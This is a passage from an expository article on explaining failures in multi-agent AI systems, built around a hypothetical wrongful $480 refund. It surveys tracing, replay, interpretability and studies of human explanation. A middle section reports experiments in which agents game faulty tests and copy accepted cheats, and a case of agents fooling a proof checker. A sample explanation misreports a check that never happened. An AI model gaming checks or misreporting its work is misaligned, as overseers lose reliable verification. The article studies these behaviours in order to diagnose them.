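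Compute limits them too. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. An investigator therefore first has to choose a step using the trace or a replay. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the compute needed by averaging activations over a stretch of text. Averaging made inventions easier to detect until the stretch became longer than the invention, but it hid information present at only a few tokens.

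### Who can look inside

If the checker runs on a closed model, the retailer can't use any of these methods, because the provider's interface returns text and sometimes word probabilities, but not activations. Anthropic could investigate Opus 4.6 because it has the weights. A customer, an auditor or a court would have to ask the provider to do the analysis, and couldn't repeat it independently.

Running the refund transcript through an open-weight model instead would produce a finding only about that model, just as using a replacement model in a replay would. The finding might still suggest an explanation to test on the original checker.

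If the checker is an open-weight model, the retailer can recompute activations it didn't save by running the recorded text through the same version of the model. The results will match the originals apart from small rounding differences. This works only if the log contains everything the model read and wrote, including its system prompt and reasoning. The retailer can then use one of the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for popular open models, if there is one for the checker's model. A probe takes more preparation because it needs many labelled examples of past checks.

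Investigators may also have access to the internals of some models in a system but not others. If the checker uses an open-weight model and the orchestrator a closed one, an investigator could examine the checker's internals to help explain the approval, but would have only text and replays to explain the payment.

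## Whether explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the system

Reading a model's reasoning or its activations explains one step at a time. An investigator of the refund could find good explanations for why the search returned the old page, why the checker approved, and why the orchestrator paid. Researchers disagree about whether such explanations together explain the $480 payment, or whether a system of agents needs a different kind of explanation.

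### Why they should add up

A model's weights normally don't change during a run, and the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. An earlier step can therefore affect a later one only through something the surrounding software passes along or stores, such as a message, a file or a memory note. That software is ordinary code that a developer can read.

Treat every model, tool and search as a component. Let xₜ be everything that the component at step t receives, and let yₜ be what it produces. The probability of the whole run is then a product with one factor per step:

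```
p(run) = p(y₁ | x₁) × p(y₂ | x₂) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ)
```

The code builds each input xₜ from the original request, earlier outputs and stored data. There is no extra factor for "the system". If an investigator can explain why each component produced its output from its actual input, and can read how the code built that input, they have explained the whole run, because each explanation starts from what the previous one explained.

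The argument seems sound, but it needs three conditions:

- The record covers every interface. If two agents could edit a shared file that the tracing code ignored, one of them might change its behaviour for a reason that the record doesn't contain.
- Each explanation is faithful on the input that actually occurred. Knowing how the checker usually behaves is not enough to explain one approval.
- The record includes memory and the environment as they were. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, point out that a web agent can go through identical internal computations before and after a website updates its content, yet get different results.

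### How small errors accumulate

Faithfulness is probably the hardest condition to meet, and small errors add up. If 20 accounts are independent and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Steps explained | Chance that all accounts are right, at 95% each | Accuracy needed per account for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 97.4% |
| 6 | 74% | 98.3% |
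| 20 | 36% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 99.8% |

The 36% figure assumes that the accounts' errors are independent. If one faulty method produced all 20 accounts, so that they were always right or wrong together, the chance that all were right would be 95%. If no two accounts were ever wrong together, it could be as low as zero.

An investigator also doesn't need an account of every step. The payment depended on the search, the subagent's report, the approval and the orchestrator's last call, so a mistake about the email note would matter little if the note had no influence. Investigators can check neighbouring accounts against each other. If the account of the subagent implies that it reported the date as uncertain, but the orchestrator's recorded input contains no such warning, the account is wrong. They can also test several links at once by replaying the run with the current page swapped in and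 seeing whether the refund still goes out. The arithmetic is a good reason to explain few steps and test those explanations, but it doesn't show that explanations of parts can't be combined.

### The case against adding them up

Zhu and colleagues argue that agentic systems have "emergent failure modes", meaning failures that no collection of component explanations captures. They ask readers to imagine diagnosing a failure with a map of the pixels that influenced the vision component, a list of the words that a reasoning model attended to, and a log of tool calls. They see three obstacles:

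- The explanations use different units, so there is no obvious way to compare attention to the wrong part of an image with the choice of a wrong tool.
- Errors often surface late, so explaining each action at its own step doesn't explain why the whole sequence failed.
- Production systems handle many requests at once. A failure can leave thousands of component explanations, and it may have come from two requests competing for the same resource instead of from a bad decision.

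Most of these problems arise when a system doesn't meet the conditions above. Provenance links connect the old page at step 2 to the payment at step 6. Trace IDs separate overlapping requests. If competition for a server caused a timeout, the log needs to include the timeout.

The mismatch in units is more serious, since nobody can add a pixel map to a log. An investigator can instead estimate, for each component, how much the rate of wrong refunds would change if that component had delivered something else. These estimates share a unit, and Shapley values can divide the effect between two errors when both were needed to cause a wrong refund.

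Zhu and colleagues don't report an experiment in which every component was explained correctly but the failure remained unexplained. Neither do Chaduvula and colleagues, because they never explained their agents' individual decisions. Zhu and colleagues propose building benchmarks with engineered failures and judging explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures. That would be a fair way to settle whether explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the system.

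*Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a framework called ATLIS, which applies five layers of analysis across five stages of a system's deployment. The last column of the table shows how the layers apply to the refund.

| Layer | What it examines | Example from the refund system |
|---|---|---|
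| Behavioural monitoring | Actions that an observer can see | An alert that more refunds than usual break the policy |
| Mechanistic analysis | The inside of one model | Whether the checker's activations contained a sign that it needed to open the page |
| Abstraction bridging | How internals relate to higher-level reasoning | Whether that sign had any connection to the checker's written reasons |
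| Multi-agent analysis | Coordination between agents | The doubt about the date, which the subagent's report left out |
| Safety and alignment | Whether behaviour stays within set limits | Whether the orchestrator could pay $480 without a person's approval |

The researchers sensibly propose running lightweight monitoring all the time and more demanding analyses only when something looks wrong. Their slides give the example of a system that helps with referrals to palliative care. Monitoring flags a drift in the system's behaviour, the middle layers trace the drift to how the system weighted its memories and to a hand-off, and the last layer checks the safety limits and alerts a clinician. They say methods that explain single outputs would miss this problem because it came from components interacting over time.

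The example is an illustration rather than a test, and it is less of a problem for explanations of parts than it first appears. Memory and hand-offs are both interfaces, so if the system had recorded what its memory supplied and what the hand-off contained, an investigator examining the run one component at a time could have found both causes.

### Explaining a past run and predicting the next one

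Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one:

- **Explanation:** an investigator can explain a past run from its parts.
- **Prediction:** a developer can predict how the system will behave from parts studied alone.

A past run comes with a record of what each part received. For a prediction, the developer also has to know what inputs the parts will create for one another:

```
how often a component does something in the system
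  = Σ over inputs x of (how often the system produces x) × (how often the component does it, given x)
```

Testing a component on its own measures the second factor, and only for the inputs the tester thought of. For example, the retailer could test its checker on a thousand reports that link to pages with dates and learn little about how it treats a page without one. It could therefore be possible to explain a system's decision even when no one could have predicted it.

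### Choosing which parts to explain

Aghzal and Geva's group takes an intermediate position and divides agent failures into two types. In a surface-level failure, the output is malformed, as when an agent leaves a closing bracket off an otherwise valid command. In a trajectory-level failure, each action may look fine but the agent is doing the wrong thing. In their example, an agent had to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com, but it ran a Google search and ended up on Wikipedia. The refund is a trajectory-level failure, since every message in the run was well formed.

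They think existing internal methods can partly explain surface-level failures in agents but fall short on trajectory-level ones. Several steps may execute normally after a wrong decision, so someone who examines the model where the failure becomes visible may be examining the wrong step. They propose using behavioural evidence to find candidate steps, then testing those steps with targeted interventions inside the model. In their later web-agent paper, Aghzal and colleagues cite their related proposal for several levels of attribution, which also combines behavioural and internal analysis.

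They consider the objection that behavioural tests are enough on their own. They reply that such tests show when agents fail but not which internal computation is responsible, and may miss rare failures. If researchers knew how a model commits to a plan, they could monitor that mechanism and intervene early. The reply is reasonable, but the benefit is still mostly unproven, because in their own study of agents that named missing page elements, they predicted the error without finding its mechanism.

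They answer the objection that better training would fix the failures by arguing that training can change a model in ways that tests miss. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code has caused misbehaviour in unrelated areas.

This position is compatible with explaining a run from its parts. It mainly concerns which parts are worth explaining and how deeply. The researchers acknowledge that some failures will fall between their two types.

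### Whether groups of agents are easier to read

Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, argue almost the opposite of Zhu and colleagues. In most artificial systems that researchers can fully understand, each unit is very simple. A cell in a cellular automaton, for example, follows a small lookup table. Language-model agents are far more complicated inside, but they usually communicate in natural language, so an observer can read their messages.

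They list six sources of evidence. Four are available for a single model: its behaviour, the inputs that affected its output, the concepts in its activations, and its circuits. The other two are especially relevant to agents: what an agent writes as it works or answers when questioned, and what agents leave in their shared surroundings, such as files and tool calls. In TerraLingua, a simulated society whose agents have limited resources and lifespans, an observer called the "AI Anthropologist" reconstructs the society's history from logs and objects the agents left behind.

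The refund system has some of this extra evidence. A single model might have assumed the page was current without writing anything about it. Because the retailer split up the work, an investigator can read, edit and replay a report, an approval and the instructions to a checker.

More text doesn't guarantee a true explanation. Najarro and colleagues warn that agents' accounts of themselves can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend combining several sources. Zhu and colleagues write that an explanation obtained by questioning a model depends on the questions asked, so two investigators might get different explanations.

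*Conversable Complexity* argues from readable messages, which supports the claim that groups of models are easier to explain than single models, but it is a perspective paper and doesn't measure this. It gives no reason to think that groups are easier to predict, because it starts from the premise that populations of models show dynamics absent from isolated ones.

### What agents reveal only jointly

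In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether a group carries information that its members don't carry separately. Ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know one another's guesses or the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

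The game is difficult because agents that respond identically overshoot. If all ten raise their guesses by 10, the total rises by 100. They do better if some change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona, with an occupation and personality traits. In the third, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what other agents might do.

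The analysis uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how many bits of uncertainty about Y disappear when someone learns X. Information decomposition splits what two sources reveal about an outcome into four parts:

```
I(X₁, X₂ ; Y) = shared + only in X₁ + only in X₂ + synergy
```

Synergy is information that neither source provides without the other. Take the refund figures from the replay example, where the search and the checker each fail 30% of the time, independently, and a wrong refund needs both failures:

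```
Information about whether the wrong refund goes out
  from both facts together       0.436 bits
  from the search result alone   0.172 bits
  from the check alone           0.172 bits
  left over                      0.092 bits
```

Someone who studied the two components separately and added up the results would miss at least 0.092 bits. The exact synergy depends on how much information counts as shared. If none does, which seems natural for independent errors, the synergy is 0.092 bits. A common rule sets the shared part equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, 0.172 bits, and the synergy rises to 0.264. (Riedl says that overestimating the shared part makes estimates of synergy more conservative, but in this equation a larger shared part means more synergy.)

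In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose synergy as the test for calling behaviour emergent. They acknowledge that synergy has competing definitions with some incompatible aims, and that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more sources.

With ten agents, Riedl therefore measured synergy in pairs and used a simpler test for the whole group. Let V be the group's error, meaning its total minus the target, and let Xₖ be agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target:

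```
score = I(V now ; V next round) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now ; V next round)
```

A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions added together. After correction for statistical bias, typical scores were above zero in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant result at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so it doesn't justify concluding that any particular group was more than the sum of its parts.

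The instruction to think about others clearly changed how the groups behaved, but it didn't significantly change how often they succeeded. Three agents' guesses together helped to predict the group's next error only when the groups had this instruction, and even then the third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair. Neither synergy nor shared information predicted success by itself, but groups that had both did better (p = 0.014). Larger models from three other developers gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop overshooting.

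The results come from one artificial game and mostly from measurements of pairs of agents. The series of guesses were also short, which makes information hard to estimate. The results suggest that studying each agent separately loses information that would help predict what the group will do next, but they don't count against explaining a past round. Synergy is a reason to examine the agents together, and a complete record of the round lets an investigator do that. It contains all ten guesses and the feedback, so an investigator could see that the total overshot because most agents had raised their guesses at the same time.

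### Agents that cheat after seeing a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides a more direct test. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to stop and report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could instead cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

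Some agents worked alone, and others had a file containing their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. The results for the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, were:

| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem alone, plus a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
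| A team's empty record, without that sentence | 6% |
| A team's empty record, with that sentence | 33% |
| A team's record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team's record with an accepted cheat | 94% |

A developer who tested this model alone would have expected about 7% of its agents to cheat. Based on the last two rows, about 49% would cheat in a real system where half the agents saw an accepted cheat and half saw only honest work. This is strong evidence against predicting a system's behavior from parts studied in isolation, at least when the tests leave out what the parts will read in the system.

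The same results support explaining a run from its parts. Being in a team had little effect by itself, since agents in a team rarely cheated when they had an empty record and no acceptance sentence. Adding the sentence made even lone agents cheat often. Cheating depended on the text each agent received, as we would expect if explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the system.

Another pair of experiments supports the same conclusion. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, even when the record for that problem was empty (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% compared with 32%). The influence seems to have stayed mostly in the conversation, which a developer could record.

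Vaid also kept the cheat identical and changed only the information about it in the record. When the record included an added line about an audit overturning the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Agents often cited the acceptance as a justification in their reasoning, but the label experiments are better evidence that it mattered.

Approval can't be the whole explanation, though. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. The record may also have helped by showing agents code that worked.

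The share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% with no accepted cheat in the record to 86% with one. For gpt-5.6-terra, it rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so testing it in isolation would have given the right prediction.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, with no warnings, the share of cheaters was 11% in the round after the cheat appeared and 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

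An investigator could explain each of the roughly 760 submissions in one of these networks by what the agent that made it had read. The list might be correct but nearly useless to a reader, who would want to know that cheating passed between neighbours and that warnings slowed it. A good explanation of a large system needs a summary of the pattern as well as accounts of the parts. The summary describes how similar influences repeated across many agents, and doesn't require a separate group-level cause.

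A developer might also be able to predict the spread by measuring how one agent responds when none, one or several of its neighbours cheat, and then simulating the network. Vaid didn't try this, and one result suggests it would be difficult. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, so a response measured on one problem may be useless for predicting behaviour on the next.

The experiments have other limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and language models confirmed which submissions were cheats. A retailer's checker might therefore copy careless approvals at a very different rate. The retailer can find out by testing the checker on inputs from real runs, including any records of earlier approvals that the checker would normally receive.

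The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside these experiments, in which a group of agents worked on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true, and the automatic check accepted the result. A shared library stored every accepted proof, and agents looking there for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. Each step was something a component did or read, so the case looks explainable from its parts.

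Reading something before cheating doesn't prove that it caused the cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that shared exploits on a message board. It is unclear how much the messages influenced the agents that read them, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. To measure how much difference the messages made, an investigator would have to rerun an agent from the point where it found the board, with the messages removed.

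### If models exchanged activations instead of text

A subagent could pass its activations to the orchestrator instead of text, if the two used the same model or if a trained converter sat between them. The argument for adding up explanations would still hold in principle, because the activations would be one more input to record. But they would take more space than text. With 4,096 numbers per token at two bytes each, a 100-token message would need about 800 kilobytes for a single layer, compared with about 400 bytes as text.

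Replay would also still work. To test whether the activations influenced the decision, the retailer could replace the recorded ones with those the subagent produces after reading the current policy page, then see whether the orchestrator still pays. Finer tests would be harder, because "the policy allows this refund" is easy to delete from a written message, but nobody may know which numbers to change to remove that claim from the activations.

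Judging support would be harder still, because a reviewer can compare a written report with the policy page but can't do the same with a list of numbers. A natural language autoencoder might put the numbers into words, though its descriptions can include invented details. Najarro and colleagues expect groups of agents to offer extra readability, but most of it would disappear because it depends on natural language.

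The retailer could require the subagent to send a written summary along with its activations, but the summary might leave out something the orchestrator used. To check, the retailer could rerun the orchestrator many times with only the summary. If the orchestrator paid much more or less often than it did with both, the summary would not be enough to explain the payment.

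## Writing the explanation and checking it against the trace

An investigator who has traced and replayed the refund still has to write an explanation that other people can use. If the investigator gives a language model the whole log and asks it what happened, readers can't tell which statements come from the log and which the model filled in, though this method is the quickest and the result usually reads well. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, by Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, describes a method in which software first builds a structured report, with a pointer to the log for every positive finding, and a model then puts that report into words.

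### Building a structured report

1. **Normalize the trace.** Software converts the log into one sequence of steps with fixed types of entry, such as tool input, tool output, reflection and error. It keeps tool inputs and outputs apart, because the agent wrote the inputs and its environment returned the outputs.
2. **Split the goal into requirements.** Each requirement is small enough to check by itself.
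3. **Record what the agent acted as if it knew.** A model infers this from the agent's next action. An agent that pays a refund is acting as if the refund is due, whatever went on inside it.
4. **Record the evidence separately.** Internal evidence is text the agent produced, such as its reflections. External evidence is what tools returned.
5. **Attach pointers.** The model has to cite a log entry for each finding. Ordinary code rejects citations that don't exist or are of the wrong type, and a requirement with no valid citation stays open. An optional check tests whether the cited text really establishes the requirement.
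6. **Label the result** by a fixed rule, shown in the table.
7. **Write the prose.** The model that does this receives only the report and may refer only to items in it.

| Agent acted as if the requirement was met | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Mismatch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | No |
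| No | No | No | Genuine gap | No |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | Yes |

For the refund, the simplest approach is to write one report per agent. One requirement is that the policy page is in force. Suppose the log includes the three agents' reasoning, and the document server's log shows that the checker never opened the page.

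| Agent and next action | Internal evidence that the page is in force | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy subagent reports that the policy allows the refund | None: it wrote that the page may be old | None: the page has no date | Ungrounded |
| Checker approves | None: it wrote only that the subagent had read the page | None: it didn't open the page | Ungrounded |
| Orchestrator requests the payment | Its own statement that the checker confirmed the page is current | None: it received only "Approved" | Self-grounded |

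The third label hides the problem that the first two identify, because the scheme counts the orchestrator's mistaken inference as internal evidence and so doesn't treat the payment as a mismatch. In a system that delegates work, it would be safer to flag any self-grounded claim about what another agent did until someone has checked that agent's own record.

The labels also have no place for evidence against a requirement. The subagent's remark that the page may be old gets the same entry as no remark at all. This matters because contrary evidence is often available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that most of the traces already contained evidence that would have prevented the failure, but no component had used it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed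 an interface that marks requirements the evidence contradicts separately from those whose status is unknown. The structured report could do the same.

The method isn't designed to check whether an agent's conclusions are correct. The investigator has to find the current policy separately and add it, as with the provenance graph.

### How the method performed

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents using tools to answer questions from two benchmarks, GAIA and HotpotQA. One agent alternated between reasoning and tool calls, a second worked from a plan, and a third had produced the public traces in the TRAIL collection. The same small Gemini model generated every explanation in one of three ways: by the full method, by filling in the whole report in one attempt and passing it to the same narrator, or by explaining the raw trace directly.

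For 32 of the traces, a human annotator also wrote a reference report. The score for a generated report was the share of the reference's entries that it reproduced correctly:

```
score = entries that match the reference, over all steps
        ÷ entries in the reference, over all steps
```

The full method averaged 0.816, and the single attempt averaged 0.061. An entry counted as wrong if any of its labels or citations was wrong, and 74% of the single-attempt reports scored zero. The gap therefore partly shows how hard it is to fill in a complicated form in one go. The full method did worst on the TRAIL traces (0.644), which mostly contain the agent's reasoning and no explicit calls to external tools.

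The next table shows how often a human and a model judge rated the finished prose positively.

| Human / model judge | Full method | Report filled in at one attempt | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the trace | 100% / 97% | 87% / 48% | 48% / 26% |
| Complete | 94% / 94% | 48% / 71% | 70% / 100% |
| Well written | 94% / 100% | 87% / 100% | 57% / 48% |
| Good overall | 97% / 91% | 55% / 68% | 22% / 83% |

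The bottom right cell is a reason for caution about having a model review explanations. The judge rated 83% of the direct explanations positively, compared with 22% for the human. Across all three methods, it gave a negative overall rating to only 11 of the 33 explanations that the human had rated negatively. It did much better on faithfulness, where it compared the prose with the full method's structured report and flagged 14 of the 16 explanations that the human considered unfaithful to the trace.

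Direct explanation was also unreliable for long traces. It produced nothing usable for 99 of the 548 traces, even with up to 20 attempts each, whereas the full method never failed. The human ratings cover only 12 different questions, and all the tasks were question answering. The raters judged the quality of the explanations, so the study doesn't show whether a reader could use one to find a fault.

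### Two explanations of the refund, and one to avoid

Suppose the investigator has also replayed the run with each version of the policy page. An explanation for the developer might read:

> The orchestrator requested a $480 refund (span 11) and the retailer paid it (span 12, bank statement). The policy in force forbids this refund (policy archive). The search had returned a superseded page with no date (span 05). The policy subagent wrote that the page might be old (span 06, reasoning) but left this out of its report (span 06, output). The checker approved the refund (span 10) without opening the page (document server's log). The old page helped cause the payment. When we reran everything after the search, 6 of 20 runs with the old page paid the refund, and none of the 20 with the current page did (replay log). We didn't test whether the note about email (span 07) had any influence. We don't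 know why the checker relied on the subagent.

The customer needs less detail. Say that the current policy allows refunds for 30 days and the old one allowed 60:

> We refunded you $480 by mistake (span 12, bank statement). Our policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and you asked after 41 days (policy archive, order record). Our software used an old version of the policy that allowed 60 days (span 05), and our check didn't catch the error (span 10). If you think we have this wrong, a member of staff can review it (complaints procedure).

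The references in brackets stay in the retailer's file, and the customer gets the text without them. Here is a third version, of the kind a model might write from the raw log:

> The system carefully reviewed the refund policy and found that the customer qualified. A second agent independently verified that the policy was current. Since the customer preferred email, the system resolved the request promptly with a full refund.

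This explanation is the easiest of the three to read, and each sentence has some connection to the log. But there is no record of an independent check, and the document server's log contradicts the claim that one took place. The word "since" implies that the email note had a causal role, which nobody tested. The explanation also doesn't mention that the date was missing, which is probably the most useful detail for the developer.

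### Checking the finished text

Four checks would catch these faults:

- **Records.** Split the text into single claims and open the record behind each one. Span 10, for example, supports "the checker approved" but not "the checker verified the page".
- **Omissions.** Go through the report's mismatches and open requirements, and make sure that the text mentions any that matter. It should also name gaps in the log. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies wanted to know what an agent had looked for and not found, and which other options it had.
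- **Causal wording.** The rule that "because" needs an experiment also applies to less obvious wording, such as "since" and "led to". If nobody tested the cause, describe the order of events instead.
- **Uncertainty.** Give the number of replays as well as the result. No wrong refunds in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

Software can do part of the third check. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system that splits a draft explanation into claims and tests the doubtful ones on the model being explained. In one example, the claim is that a game-playing agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron. The system can remove the iron from the game and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. It deletes or rewrites refuted claims, and omits inconclusive ones or marks them as uncertain.

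To score the explanations, an evaluator used each one to predict what the agent would do in altered situations. With claim testing, 46% of the predictions were right, compared with 20% for the best alternative, a dashboard of standard explanation tools. Asking the writing model to reflect on its own draft gave 18%. Explanations from a model that only reworded the tools' output scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but led to correct predictions just 14% of the time.

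The test covered 41 scenarios in one game. It also checked each explanation using predictions drawn from that explanation's own claims, so a cautious explanation may have had an easier test. In the refund system, the equivalent test is a replay, which is worth running only for claims that affect what somebody will do next.

### Matching the log and matching the cause

Vineis and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it matches the trace, but such an explanation may still misrepresent what caused the behaviour. For example, "The orchestrator read a note about email and then paid" matches the log, but many readers would conclude that the note influenced the payment, whether or not it did.

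Karvonen and colleagues give an example of the evidence that the stronger claim requires. When Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, it misstated the function's output range in 26 of 30 responses. Saying that the model got the range wrong only describes the transcript. To find a cause, the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, and the error appeared in just 1 of 30 responses. This result justifies writing that the parameter names caused the error. The researchers still treat their written explanations as less certain than the experiments, because an explanation may be partly wrong or leave out other causes.

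Testing for causes doesn't settle which explanation is best, because accepted measures of faithfulness can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small model that has four inputs and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different weights to the inputs:

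| Weights | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the weights and the actual drops. The other two measures use only the two inputs with the largest weights. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the model keeps only those two, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when those two are removed. A different explanation scores best on each measure, and none of these results is an error.

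The same thing can happen with an explanation of the refund that names only the old page. It does well on comprehensiveness because replacing that page always prevents the payment. It does badly on sufficiency because keeping the page and redrawing everything after it leads to payment only 30% of the time. In the variant where either the page or a memory note was enough to cause the payment, the results are reversed.

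Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right measure depends on what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. They illustrate this with the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons. The notice would give an applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly no reason to check it.

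Their analysis covers single predictions, so applying it to agents' traces goes beyond it. It still suggests a sensible rule for the refund, which is to write either "the payment would not have happened without the old page" or "the old page was enough to cause it", and then run the test for that claim.

### Whether explanations help people

The most positive result comes from a small study, *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026), in which 20 people each saw three failed runs of a coding agent. They saw one run as a raw trace, one with an added explanation from a general chatbot, and one as a structured report with a diagram, a root cause and suggested fixes.

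| Accuracy in identifying the root cause | Raw trace | Chatbot's explanation added | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten software developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Ten people in non-technical jobs | 18% | 52% | 76% |

The developers were also faster with the structured report, taking 3.0 minutes compared with 8.4 with the raw trace. But the report named the root cause, so the test partly measured whether the developers could read it. The software had classified 26 of the 32 failures correctly, and the results don't show how the developers did when the software was wrong.

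In a controlled study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge whether a web agent's answers were correct, when half of them were wrong. The new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the trace. It marked whether each requirement was met based on the agent's own reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick.

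People judged 77.1% of the answers correctly with this interface and 72.9% with the ordinary trace, which is no meaningful difference. They identified wrong answers faster with the interface (230 seconds compared with 271), but when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it (an average of 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6). Some defended their mistakes by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. A structured report that displayed "self-grounded" as a green tick could have the same effect on someone reviewing the refund.

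*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when 36 people worked with a coding agent. They readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but when they missed faults that didn't, they were often highly confident. This is a good reason to put mismatches at the top of an explanation. Smaller studies of debugging tools are harder to interpret. The eight participants in *XAgen* (2025) found it easier to locate failures in multi-agent workflows, but *DiLLS* (2026), a study of a similar tool, acknowledges that it had no ground truth for checking people's diagnoses.

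Explanations may also help people predict what a model will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and model judges to guess a model's yes-or-no answers to altered questions. Both did better after reading the model's explanation of its original answer. The weaker model judge improved by about 31 percentage points on average, and the stronger one by about 15. Better prose doesn't seem to be the reason, since rewriting the most influential evidence as fluent text produced only very small gains in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). Model judges are also an imperfect substitute for people because they can make predictions without relying on the explanation, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

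A complete explanation may be worse for customers than none. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) analysed responses from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone, both of which followed explicit goals and rules. People who received explanations trusted the systems no more than people who received none. In two of six scenarios, those who received full explanations were less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly. Shorter answers to "why this instead of that?" led to more trust than full explanations. Trust isn't always deserved, and a language-model system is much less predictable than these two. But the result supports answering the customer's likely question of why the retailer paid the refund and now wants it back.

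## From causes to the people and organisations who must answer

The replays of the refund run point to two errors: the search returned an old page, and the check missed it. Neither component can repay the $480, apologise or appear in court. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity*, a survey of how organisations identify AI agents, that an agent has no legal personhood and gets its authority from a person or an organisation. An investigator therefore has to identify the people or organisations responsible for the search and the check.

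Suppose five parties are involved. A model provider supplies the checker's model. A software firm, the system builder, wrote the agents' instructions and connected them to the retailer's tools. The retailer deployed the system. One of its employees is responsible for keeping the policy page up to date, and another supervises refunds.

### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean at least four things here:

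- Causal contribution: something the party did, or failed to do, helped bring about the refund.
- Failure in an assigned role: the party didn't do a job it had accepted.
- Moral blame: the party knew or should have known better, and could have acted differently.
- Legal liability: the law makes the party pay compensation or accept a penalty.

| Party | Causal contribution | Failure in role | Moral blame | Legal liability |
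|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its model wrote the approval | Only if the model fell short of what the provider promised | Little, unless it hid a known fault | Mostly depends on its contracts |
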